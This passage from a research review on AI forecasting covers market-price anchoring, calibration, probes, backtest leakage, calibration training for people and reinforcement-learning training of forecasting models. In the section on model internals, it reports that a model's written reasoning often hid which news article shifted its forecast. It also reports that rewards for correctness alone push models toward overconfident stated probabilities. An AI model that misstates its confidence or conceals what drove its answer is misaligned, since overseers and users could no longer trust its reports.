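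Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts against the market. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The test used the market price on the due date, which was ten days newer than the price the forecasters had seen, although *The Copier Line* describes the forecasts as losing to the price they had seen. The newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the displayed price, so forecasts could be worse than the newer price and still improve on the displayed one. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than copying the displayed price would have.

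The strongest systems seem to do more than copy market prices. Cassi's system scored 5.7 index points higher than copying would, and the superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored 4.7 points higher. If only these two are tested, because other people had singled them out before the analysis, both beat even the newer price (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). A high correlation with the market doesn't prove that a system is copying, since two good forecasters who read the same news should often agree.

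A more direct test is to hide the market price from the forecasting system. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (*AIA Forecaster*, 2025) built a system at the investment firm Bridgewater and ran it with and without prices on 76 market questions from ForecastBench. They blocked the main prediction-market sites so the system could not look up the prices itself. The table gives the Brier scores.

| | Price hidden | Price shown |
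|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Model chose its own searches | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The market price alone scored 0.096. With search, the system was more accurate than the market even though it was not given the price, but 76 questions is a small sample and the outcomes were already known when the test ran. Without search, the system was less accurate than the market even when it was given the price.

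Alur and colleagues then assembled a harder test from 322 actively traded markets on politics, economics and technology, with forecasts at five dates for each. The market was more accurate than the system, with a Brier score of 0.111 compared with 0.126. An average of the two that gave the system about a third of the weight scored 0.106, better than either alone. Copying market prices could not have produced that gain, so the system's forecasts must have contained some information that the prices lacked.

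Murphy's results are similar. On 200 market questions from late 2025, Murphy's system scored 83.8 on the Brier Index with market prices in the prompt, and the market prices alone scored 81.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most questions that people ask a research assistant have no market price, so scores obtained without prices are a better guide to accuracy on them.

### Whether models hedge or are overconfident

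An overall score does not show whether a model's forecasts are too cautious or too confident. Alur and colleagues describe the models they used in 2025 as too cautious. They say the models often forecast 60% for an event with a true probability of 85%, and may give 95% to an outcome that is certain, to allow for the unexpected. They suspect the cause is training on human ratings, which may reward cautious answers, but they don't test this.

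Their main numerical evidence is that moving the system's forecasts away from 50% improved its Brier score. However, each forecast was an average of ten runs, and averaging can itself leave probabilities too close to 50%. Suppose ten well-calibrated forecasters each hold a different piece of evidence for an event, and each says 70%. Someone with all ten pieces would give a higher probability, but the average is still 70%. Alur and colleagues also improved the superforecasters' median by moving it away from 50%, and the way language models are trained can't explain that improvement. The improvement in the system's score shows that the combined forecasts were too cautious, but not how much of that caution was in each run.

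The example of an 85% forecast reduced to 60% is also more extreme than the typical case. In log-odds, that forecast shrinks from 1.73 to 0.41, so reversing the change would take a multiplier of 4.3. The multiplier that worked best for the system's forecasts was 2.27.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite error in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model that its developers had trained for forecasting by reinforcement learning. In this training, the model tries many answers and the software strengthens whatever led to the rewarded ones. The questions had short free-text answers, such as the name of an organization, and the model gave a probability that its own answer was right. These probabilities averaged about 50%, but only about 37% of the answers were correct. The model was overconfident when it gave high probabilities. Answers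 given 93% were right 70% of the time, and those given 75% were right 44% of the time, while probabilities below 50% were close to correct.

Reinforcement learning could plausibly cause overconfidence. If the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, a confident mistake gets the same reward as a hesitant one. But measuring overconfidence only after training can't show that the training caused it. That would require also testing the same model on the same questions before training.

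The two findings are compatible. A model can easily be too sure of an answer it picked from many possibilities, while the same model might be too cautious when asked for the probability of an event someone else proposed. The yes-or-no results in the previous section show a third pattern. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini all leaned toward "yes", which makes a forecast too high whether it started above or below 50%.

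*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven Metaculus analyses published in May, describes bots that mistook an open question for a resolved one and gave a nearly certain answer. Among the prizewinning bots of fall 2025, those whose makers capped their probabilities tended to score better. Even a system that is too cautious on most questions can need such a cap.

The review also reports that recalibrating bots from the first half of 2025 lowered their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. This shows that the bots were miscalibrated, but not in which direction. Murphy found small gains from recalibrating the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and larger ones when the model was not given market prices. Recalibrating Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no clear overall gain. No single correction suits all models, so anyone building a research assistant needs to check that assistant's calibration,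 and check it again after changing the model.

### What a model's internal signals add

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal computations predict its accuracy better than its stated probabilities do. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict whether the model's answer would be correct, using the numbers the network computes as it processes text. On 3,020 answers from Eternis-Forecaster 8B, the probe had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities.

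The probe was no better than the stated probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, both methods ranked the right one higher about 76% of the time. For this model, the probe therefore improved only calibration, and ordinary recalibration of the stated probabilities might have done the same.

Two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, were much worse calibrated. Probes cut the expected calibration error from 0.287 to 0.054 for GLM-4.7-Flash and from 0.255 to 0.102 for GLM-4.5-Air. This metric measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction, so these figures do not show whether the models were overconfident. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the stated probabilities did, even after the researchers removed cases where the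 model's reasoning had already given a probability. For GLM-4.7-Flash, it was uncertain after a similar check whether the probe did better.

The written reasoning did not reliably show what had influenced a forecast. Removing one news article from the prompt moved the stated probability by more than 5 percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of those cases, the reasoning changed no more than it normally did between repeated runs, but the probe's estimate still moved, usually in the same direction as the forecast. Someone reading an assistant's explanation could therefore miss a source that influenced the forecast.

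Much of the forecast was also determined before the model began to reason. The researchers had a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family answer immediately, then compared those answers with the ones it gave after reasoning. On 67% of questions, the immediate answer matched the one it most often gave after reasoning, and its confidence was nearly the same. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. The finding comes from one family of models, but it is a reason to doubt that a prompt will improve a probability just because it makes the explanation more careful.

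### What a sound test of a technique needs

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so researchers often use backtests, in which a system forecasts events that have already occurred. These tests are vulnerable to leakage, in which information about the outcome reaches the system through the model's training text or a search. Alur and colleagues give the example of asking whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024. Even with a date filter, a harmless-looking search for an analysis of Google's share price could return an article that gives the answer, because websites update old pages and search engines get page dates wrong.

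*AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which models told to pretend not to know past events still scored very differently from models that really did not know them. Researchers therefore choose models whose training ended before the questions opened. Murphy did this and added four safeguards: a date filter on searches, a language model that removed suspicious results, data tools that returned nothing after the forecast date, and a block on the pages used to settle the questions. A second model then found information from after the forecast date in 1.5% of the remaining search results. Alur and colleagues estimated a rate of 1.65% for their own system.

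These rates are per search result, so the share of forecasts affected can be much higher. If a forecast draws on 40 results and leaks occur independently at a rate of 1.5%, the chance of at least one leak is 45%. Real leaks probably cluster in a few questions, and many reveal nothing useful. Alur and colleagues tested how much leaks affected accuracy by replacing the forecast with 50% on every question that had at least five suspected leaks. The Brier score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166.

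Even a small amount of leakage can distort a comparison between techniques. If one version of a system searches more than the other, it will find more leaked information and may score better for that reason alone. Tests on future events avoid this problem, but their results accumulate slowly. Alur and colleagues ran such a test in August 2025. Their system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but only 64 markets had closed, too few to tell the two apart.

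The two versions should also answer the same questions, because differences in question difficulty can strongly affect scores. In Murphy's data, they accounted for 62% of the variance in performance. Murphy's system scored 73.3 on the Brier Index across two rounds, 2.8 points more than xAI's Grok 4.20, but Grok had entered only the first round, which was harder. Murphy's system scored 71.9 on that round, a lead of 1.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

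A paired comparison takes the difference between the two squared errors on each question and averages those differences. The number of questions it needs depends on how much the differences vary. Suppose their standard deviation is 0.06 and the technique lowers the Brier score by 0.006, roughly what Alur and colleagues gained by correcting their system's hedging. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of questions is

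n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.06 ÷ 0.006)² = 28² = 784,

or about 780. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the gain to 0.003 raises the requirement to about 3,100 questions.

If the two versions were tested on separate sets of questions, and the squared errors within each set had a standard deviation of 0.2, detecting the same gain of 0.006 would take about 17,400 questions per version. Testing both versions on the same questions takes far fewer because two versions of one system usually do badly on the same questions, and subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of that shared difficulty.

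Related forecasts carry less information than independent ones. Alur and colleagues used 322 markets at five dates each, which gave 1,610 forecasts. If the score differences at any two dates for the same market had a correlation of 0.5, those forecasts would carry as much information as 1,610 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 540, independent ones. That is fewer than the 784 in the example. Language models also give different answers when run again. Alur and colleagues found that scores based on a single run per question varied noticeably, even with all 1,610 forecasts. Averaging several runs of each version reduces this variation.

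Finally, any adjustment to the forecasts should be applied to both sides. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that appeared to beat a human crowd on 177 questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against the crowd's 0.0952. The system's developers had recalibrated its forecasts but not the crowd's, and before recalibration it had scored 0.0999. The apparent lead of 0.0018 was also far too small to establish with 177 questions. With a paired standard deviation of 0.06, a comparison on that many questions can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.013 or more.

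## Calibration feedback, from practice for people to training for models

Forecasters in the IARPA tournament saw their scores regularly, yet people in their third year were no better calibrated than newcomers. One possible reason is that a score mixes calibration, resolution and the difficulty of the questions, so someone who gets a bad score can't tell what to change. Calibration feedback is more specific because it compares the probabilities a person stated with how often those events happened, usually in a calibration curve. The curve might show that events the person called 90% likely happened only 70% of the time.

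With outcome feedback, forecasters learn only what happened in each case. Instruction, such as the tournament's CHAMPS KNOW course, covers general methods that don't depend on a forecaster's record. Many training programs combine both with calibration feedback, so experiments that separate the three are especially useful.

### What people learn from feedback

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, had people answer 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions and state how sure they were of each answer. After each session, according to Stone and Opel (2000) in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, participants received their calibration curve and several scores, then discussed them with a researcher for 5 to 10 minutes. Participants' calibration clearly improved, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of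 feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment, with only three sessions, had much the same result.

Calibration feedback also worked better than the alternatives in a direct comparison, *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992). Participants forecast 55 football games in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. Calibration feedback improved calibration, again in a single step, but this time only after the second round of feedback, between the second and third sessions, perhaps because 55 forecasts are too few to show a clear pattern. Outcome feedback had very little effect, and feedback about resolution did little more.

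Outcome feedback is weak because a well-calibrated forecaster who says 80% is wrong one time in five, so a single miss is almost no evidence about calibration. People have to keep a long tally to discover that their 80% forecasts come true only 65% of the time. Even after 100 such forecasts, chance will typically move the observed frequency by four or five percentage points. In the experiment with images of white blood cells, *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, novices learned the right answer after each of 100 judgments. Two of the three groups then practiced with computer predictions that were either categorical or mostly close to certain, and neither was better calibrated at the end. However, Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995) found that simple outcome feedback did improve the calibration of people forecasting stock prices.

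Calibration feedback contains no information about which events will happen, so it should not affect resolution. Stone and Opel tested this with 84 students who knew little about art. The students saw 100 slides of artworks and gave the probability that each came from the later of two periods, then repeated the task with 100 new slides. Between the two rounds, one group received personal calibration curves with a few minutes of explanation and advice, mainly to avoid extreme probabilities. Another group heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and a control group did an unrelated task. The table shows the results for the harder half of the slides in both rounds.

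| Group | Overconfidence, in percentage points | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback | 18.8 → 10.6 | 0.095 → 0.067 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.293 → 0.259 |
| Art history lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 | 0.094 → 0.090 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.287 → 0.233 |
| Neither | 18.8 → 16.8 | 0.094 → 0.093 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

Calibration feedback reduced students' overconfidence significantly more than in the control group, but it did not reduce calibration error significantly more, and it did not improve resolution. The lecture on the subject improved resolution and was the only intervention to lower the Brier score significantly more than in the control group, so it helped these students at least as much as the feedback did.

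Calibration feedback can make people underconfident. On the easier slides, the group that received it started 4.2 percentage points overconfident and ended 2.2 points underconfident. Kelly and Mandel (2024) found a clearer case in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial online course that includes six calibration tests with feedback. One task was to give a range that had a 90% chance of containing a city's population. The analysts' ranges were too narrow before the course, and their calibration improved after it. The other task was to judge true-or-false statements about which of two cities was larger. The analysts started out underconfident on this task, and the course made them more so.

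The study had no control group, but the opposite results on the two tasks would be hard to explain if the course had taught analysts to recognize how much they knew. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mostly taught them to be less confident, perhaps partly because its materials discussed overconfidence much more than underconfidence. Such a general lesson would also explain why people in the earlier experiments learned so quickly and why the benefit often failed to carry over, because people can learn to lower every probability in one session, but doing so helps only on tasks where they are overconfident.

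Personal tutoring is expensive, and attempts to replace it with software have had mixed results. In *Automated calibration training for forecasters*, Stone, Luu and colleagues (2023) gave people automated feedback on their forecasts of baseball games and, in a second experiment, of whether players would go bust in a version of blackjack. The feedback lowered people's confidence, and in the blackjack experiment this reduced overconfidence and improved calibration. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2024) trained business students with an app for less than half an hour. In an exploratory study of 153 students forecasting college football, they found modest improvements in calibration and Brier scores.

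The largest of these studies, *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025), found no benefit in two experiments with 610 and 871 people. Participants chose the larger of two urban areas and stated their confidence. Some learned only whether each answer was right, while others also received a score for every answer and, after each block of questions, a summary of how over- or underconfident they had been. Neither group's calibration improved. A single summary figure may be less useful than a full calibration curve and a conversation about it, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

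### Showing a model its record

The closest equivalent for a language model is to put its past record in the prompt, or in a memory file that it reads before each forecast. For example, the record might show that 140 of the last 200 answers the model gave with about 90% confidence were right. Providing the record doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), so any effect lasts only as long as the model is given the record. The training experiments described below all change the weights, so they provide no evidence on whether such a record improves calibration.

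A good test would guard against the problem that Kelly and Mandel found. A model might make its forecasts more cautious whenever calibration is mentioned, regardless of what was in its record. Researchers could give one copy of the model its true record, another a false record pointing in the opposite direction, and a third no record, then ask all three the same questions. If the true and false records moved the forecasts in the same direction, the model would not be using their content.

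The test should also include a fourth version, in which software corrects the finished forecasts. If the record shows that answers given with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, the software can replace 90% with 70%. Putting the record in the prompt is worthwhile only if it does better than this, for example because the model lowers its confidence most on the questions it is most likely to get wrong.

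Both uses of the record need many resolved questions. With too few, the model could try to correct a problem it doesn't have. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* notes that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 judgments or more.

### One step of training on outcomes

Developers can also train a model on resolved questions by reinforcement learning, using a proper scoring rule as the reward. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, did this with Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. They chose events that occurred after the model's original training data ended, so it could not already know the outcomes. For each question, training went through five stages:

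1. The model received a yes-or-no question and news published before a cutoff date.
2. It reasoned about the question four separate times and gave a probability each time.
3. A second language model, which could see later news, determined whether the event had happened.
4. Software scored each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, then subtracted the average score of the four.
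5. The software adjusted the weights to make the reasoning behind above-average forecasts more likely and the reasoning behind below-average forecasts less likely.

Each adjustment of the weights combined the results of 32 questions. Suppose the four forecasts for one question were 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%. The table shows the rewards after subtracting the average.

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it does not |
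|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.48 | −1.16 |
| 70% | +0.23 | −0.06 |
| 50% | −0.10 | +0.45 |
| 30% | −0.61 | +0.78 |

If the event happens, the highest forecast gets the largest reward, even if the evidence justified only 70%. A single outcome therefore always pushes the model toward one extreme or the other, and calibration comes only from the balance over many questions. The arithmetic is simplest with the Brier score. If the model states probability p, the rate at which the reward rises as p rises is 2(1 − p) when the event happens and −2p when it does not. If a share q of similar events happen, the average is

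2q(1 − p) − 2(1 − q)p = 2(q − p).

On average, training pushes a stated probability up if it is too low, down if it is too high, and not at all if it equals the event's actual frequency. It does this indirectly, by adjusting the reasoning that leads to the probability.

This kind of training uses only outcome feedback, which did little for most people in the experiments. It can work for a model because the weights accumulate the effects of thousands of outcomes without anyone having to remember them. Unlike the analysts' course, it can also correct underconfidence as readily as overconfidence.

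Dividing rewards by their standard deviation can upset this balance. The usual form of group relative policy optimization, the algorithm Turtel and colleagues used, does this for each question after subtracting the average reward. Suppose a model gives two different forecasts for each question. After the division, the better forecast always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however close they were. If 70% of similar events happen, the higher forecast gets +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, an average of +0.4. This average is the same whether the two forecasts are 95% and 90% or 65% and 60%, so training would keep pushing the model toward certainty. Turtel and colleagues subtracted the average but did not divide.

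### Why correct answers are not enough

Some questions have no list of possible answers. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model had to name someone and state the probability that the name was right.

Other kinds of reinforcement learning commonly give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.3 whether the model states 30% or 90% confidence. This reward encourages the model to guess rather than give no answer, and doesn't discourage it from stating the guess with high confidence.

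Chandak and colleagues added a form of the Brier score to the reward. If the model states probability p, this term is 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one. When the answer has a chance q of being right, its expected value is

2qp − p² = q² − (p − q)².

It is highest when p equals q, so the model does best by stating the true chance. The reward for being correct doesn't depend on p, so adding it doesn't change that result. The table gives the expected rewards for the guess with a 30% chance.

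| Model's response | Correctness only | Brier term only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses and states 90% | 0.30 | −0.27 | 0.03 |
| Guesses and states 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Answers "Unknown" and states 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Brier term alone makes reporting honest confidence the best policy, but it gives little reason to attempt hard questions. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.0025, compared with zero for "Unknown". With both terms, the guess's expected reward is 0.0525.

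The three rewards had the effects these calculations suggest. With the reward for correctness only, the model's average on the Brier term was below zero, so it would have scored better on that term by stating 0% confidence every time. With the Brier term only, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. That share fell to about 4% with both terms. The combined reward also produced more correct answers than the Brier term alone and scored about as well on the Brier term.

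These results help explain the overconfidence in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which Sarfati and colleagues measured only after training. Chandak and colleagues varied the reward while keeping the training questions the same, and only rewarding correctness alone led to a negative average score. A score below zero requires confidence far above the model's actual success rate. The comparison shows that the choice of reward can make a model overconfident, though it doesn't prove that this happened to Eternis-Forecaster 8B.

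### How much training improved the forecasts

Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions that software had generated from news articles, then tested it on questions about later events. One test set had 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, and the other had 500 more generated questions. Lower scores are better on both measures in the table.

| Model | Metaculus, Brier score | Metaculus, expected calibration error | Generated questions, Brier score | Generated questions, expected calibration error |
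|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

Before training, the model scored about as well as someone who answers 50% to every question. Afterward it was more accurate than a related model with seven times as many parameters. The gain was larger on the Metaculus questions, which people had written, even though all the training questions were generated. That makes it less likely that the model had only learned patterns specific to the generated questions.

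An earlier project from the same company, Lightning Rod Labs, used far more questions. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on about 110,000 questions, some from a prediction market and others generated by software. After they combined seven forecasts for each question, the model's Brier score was 0.193, not significantly different from the score of OpenAI's o1. Its expected calibration error, 0.042, was significantly lower than o1's. The comparison with o1 does not isolate the effect of training, because the models are different and the result combines several forecasts.

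Training can also help a model that starts out much stronger. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), the forecasting company Mantic describes training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a given date. Each prompt included research that Mantic had already collected for the question. The reward was the Brier score, which made training more stable than the logarithmic score did. On questions from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025, the model's average score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. This is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from about 65% to 69%. The trained model matched the best general models in the comparison, which included Gemini 3 Pro.

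Mantic's gain may be inflated, because its training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025 and some concerned events that came after the test questions. None of the test questions appeared in training, but later questions and outcomes could have taught the model something about what happened in the spring of 2025. Turtel and colleagues avoided this problem in *Future-as-Label* by training only on forecasts dated before February 2025 and testing only on later ones.

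For open-ended questions, Chandak and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on about 52,000 generated questions and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. They tested it on 302 new questions from May to August 2025. The trained model scored better on the Brier term than gpt-oss-120b and answered more questions correctly than Qwen3-235B. The same training raised the accuracy of an older model, Llama 3.1 8B, by 25 percentage points.

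The quality of the questions mattered a great deal. Chandak and colleagues discarded more than 90% of the about 745,000 questions that software had drafted from 248,000 news articles. Over 40% of the questions that passed the first checks contained their own answers. When the researchers trained a model without removing these leaks, it became worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned to look for the answer in the question.

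How much practice a model needs is less clear. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a guide to this kind of training, takes a model through 1,024 questions twice, with 32 forecasts per question each time. Most of the improvement comes during the first pass, much like the early gains of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants, but that pass includes more than 32,000 forecasts, compared with the 200 answers that people gave in a session. When Chandak and colleagues instead increased the number of different questions they gave Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy and its score on the Brier term kept improving.

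Training with a proper score does not always improve calibration. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained models to estimate each team's chance of winning during American football games. Rewarding each forecast by the game's outcome failed, and they write that such training degrades calibration in practice. A proper score gives honest probabilities the best expected reward, but training on a limited number of noisy outcomes may not lead a model to them.

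### Calibration or resolution

People who received calibration feedback became less overconfident but no better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. If training has only the same effect on models, a simple correction to their finished probabilities could replace it. The results in *Future-as-Label* suggest that training does more, but they don't prove it.

The square of the expected calibration error is the smallest possible value of the calibration term in the Brier score. On the Metaculus questions, this minimum fell by 0.036, from 0.047 to 0.011, while the Brier score fell by 0.068. If the true values were close to the minimum, about half of the gain came from better resolution. Perfect recalibration would then have lowered the untrained model's Brier score from 0.247 to about 0.200, still well above the 0.179 it reached through training.

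The true calibration term could have been larger, however, if the model was much more miscalibrated at some probabilities than at others, and recalibration could then have achieved more of the gain. One could test this by fitting a correction to the untrained model's forecasts on the same 5,120 questions and applying it to the test questions. Turtel and colleagues compared the trained model with a larger model and with the median of seven untrained forecasts, but not with a recalibrated version of the untrained model.

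The results on open-ended questions are stronger evidence that training improved more than calibration. Correcting a model's stated confidence can't change the name it gives for Ukraine's next prime minister, yet training increased the share of correct answers. Training also improved Mantic's model by about 7 points when it had Mantic's research and tools for building probability distributions, but by only 3 points without them. Training may therefore have improved how the model used evidence, although the experiment didn't test the research and the tools separately.

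Reinforcement learning differs substantially from the feedback in the human studies because the same reward can improve both calibration and resolution. It strengthens whole lines of reasoning, including the choice of which facts to emphasize. The students in Stone and Opel's experiment needed an art history lecture to improve their resolution, because a calibration curve couldn't teach them about art.

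### Whether the gains carry over to other subjects

An AI research assistant answers questions on many subjects, but its developers can train it only on questions with known outcomes. Chandak and colleagues tested whether training a model to forecast also improves its calibration on other kinds of questions. Their model became better calibrated on three tests that involve no forecasting: SimpleQA, which asks for short facts; GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions; and MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. The improvement transferred more broadly than Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in people.

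Even so, training only on open-ended questions did not improve the model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so the researchers included both kinds in the final version. Better scores on individual questions also evidently don't ensure that answers to related questions are consistent. A post about the project, *OpenForecaster*, reports that the model became more coherent on most types of consistency check but less coherent when asked about an event and its opposite, where violations rose by 46% on one measure.

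In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models on tasks other than forecasting, with a reward equivalent to Chandak and colleagues' Brier term alone. The training improved calibration on the subjects it covered and on others, without making the answers less accurate. But calibration error often remained high on unfamiliar subjects, and the trained models could still express high confidence in several contradictory answers. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that an assistant trained on news events is well calibrated about drug trials.

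If outcomes exist in the new subject, developers can retrain the model on them instead of relying on transfer. Lightning Rod Labs reports that it cut calibration error by about 70% by training gpt-oss-120b to predict clinical events from patients' notes, using later entries in each patient's record as the outcomes. The result shows that the method used on news also works in medicine, but not that a model trained on one would be well calibrated on the other.

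Most of these projects also leave out part of a research assistant's work. *FutureWorld* (2026) points out that Turtel and colleagues' 2025 model and Mantic's model both received information collected in advance. Their rewards could teach them how to weigh that information, but not which searches to run or when to stop looking. The questions in *Future-as-Label* also resolved within days or weeks, so the gains on its tests are little evidence of better estimates about the distant future.

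## Averaging forecasts and working in teams

Averaging forecasts requires none of the thousands of resolved questions needed to train a model to forecast, and it works on any question that has a true answer, even if nobody will ever learn it. Forecasters call a set of forecasts combined this way an ensemble.

### Why an average does well

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 90%, so their average is 75%. If the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085, while the 75% forecast has a squared error of 0.0625. If the event does not happen, their squared errors average 0.585, and the 75% forecast has a squared error of 0.5625. Either way, the squared error of the averaged forecast is 0.0225 lower than the forecasters' average squared error. This difference is the square of 0.15, the distance of each forecast from the average.

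Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, give the general rule, which dates from 1994:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average.

The last term is never negative, so an average always scores at least as well as its members do on average. The term also doesn't depend on the outcome, so anyone with several forecasts of a question can work out in advance how much better their average will score than a forecast picked at random would on average.

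The rule does not promise that the average will beat the best member. On a single yes-or-no question it can't, because the outcome is 0 or 1 and every forecast misses it in the same direction, so the closest forecast wins. An average can come out ahead of every member over many questions only if different members are closest on different questions. For two forecasters, the rule implies that the average beats the better one when

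difference between their Brier scores < ½ × mean squared difference between their forecasts.

If the two forecasts always differ by 20 percentage points, their average scores better than the stronger forecaster as long as the weaker forecaster's Brier score is less than 0.02 worse. If they always differ by 5 points, the gap in Brier scores must be less than about 0.001.

Forecasters who make the same mistakes gain little from averaging. Suppose k forecasters each have an expected Brier score of B, and let r be the average product of two forecasters' errors, as a share of B. If they always make identical errors, r is 1. The average of their forecasts then has an expected score of

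B × (r + (1 − r)/k).

| | One forecast | Average of two | Average of ten | Average of a very large number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.120 |
| r = 0.9 | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.182 | 0.180 |

In both rows, averaging two forecasts gives half of the possible gain, and averaging ten gives 90%. A higher r makes the possible gain smaller.

A developer can run one language model several times, ask several different models, or have a model read the reasoning behind other forecasts before giving its own. These options differ mainly in how many mistakes the forecasts share.

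### Repeated runs and a supervisor

The AIA Forecaster, the system that Alur and colleagues built, uses both repeated runs and a model that reads their reasoning. It handles each question in five steps:

1. Ten agents research the question separately. Each chooses its own searches and can follow up on what it finds.
2. Each agent writes out its reasoning and gives a probability.
3. A supervising model looks for disagreements among the ten, such as two different base rates, and runs new searches to settle them.
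4. The supervisor proposes a new probability and rates its confidence that the change is in the right direction. If it rates its confidence as high, the system uses the new probability. Otherwise, the system keeps the average of the ten.
5. A formula moves the result away from 50%.

Alur and colleagues tested the averaging and the supervisor on 498 ForecastBench questions, without the last step. They reported the two tests separately, each with its own score for a single run.

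| Method | Averaging test, Brier score | Supervisor test, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 | 0.1199 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 | – |
| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 | – |
| A model picks the best of the ten | – | 0.1191 |
| A model reads the ten and gives its own forecast | – | 0.1168 |
| A supervisor searches to settle disagreements | – | 0.1125 |

Averaging ten runs lowered the Brier score by 0.0042. The formula above gives an r of about 0.96, so averaging an unlimited number of runs would still have produced a score of about 0.1135. Alur and colleagues likewise found large gains from one run to five, but only modest gains from five to fifteen, on their harder set of market questions.

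For repeated runs of one model, using the mean or the median made almost no difference. The choice matters much more for people. In ForecastBench's survey of the general public, which had about 49 answers per question, the median scored 0.145 and the mean 0.159. The median ignores how extreme an outlying answer is, and members of the public probably give more wild answers than repeated runs of one model do.

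Supervisor models that read the ten forecasts did better than the plain mean only when they could also search. Both supervisors without search did worse than the mean, and their written reasoning showed that they gave too much weight to outliers. The supervisor with search beat the mean by 0.0015. That gain is small, since the two scores for a single run differ by 0.0017 on the same questions, although averages vary less than single runs do. The supervisor with search also beat all ten forecasts on 3.8% of questions, which an average cannot do on any question.

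Murphy tried a similar supervisor and found, in a preliminary result reported without figures, that it did worse than the plain mean on ForecastBench. Murphy's supervisor could search too, and it received the reasoning from each run without the final probabilities. Murphy does not mention a rule for keeping the average when the supervisor is unsure. If there was none, that could explain the difference, because the AIA Forecaster's rule discards the changes most likely to make the forecast worse. The underlying models also differed. With one small gain and one loss, developers have little reason to expect a supervisor to help their system until they have tested it there.

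Murphy found that simply averaging forecasts from several runs improved accuracy, which rose as the number of runs increased to five. Averaging the log odds did slightly better than averaging the probabilities. Averaging is most useful on questions like one from Metaculus, where five runs all started at 50% and then spread out to a standard deviation of 20 percentage points because their searches turned up different evidence.

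Averaging helps less when a system's forecasts already vary little from run to run. Keeping a running record of the evidence, as Murphy's agents normally do, cut the typical standard deviation between runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro on market questions from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0. If the spread were the same on every question, averaging five runs would lower the Brier score by a little under 0.01 without the record and by less than 0.001 with it. The record still improved the average of five runs by 5.3 points on the Brier Index, so it made the forecasts more accurate as well as more consistent.

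### Combining different models

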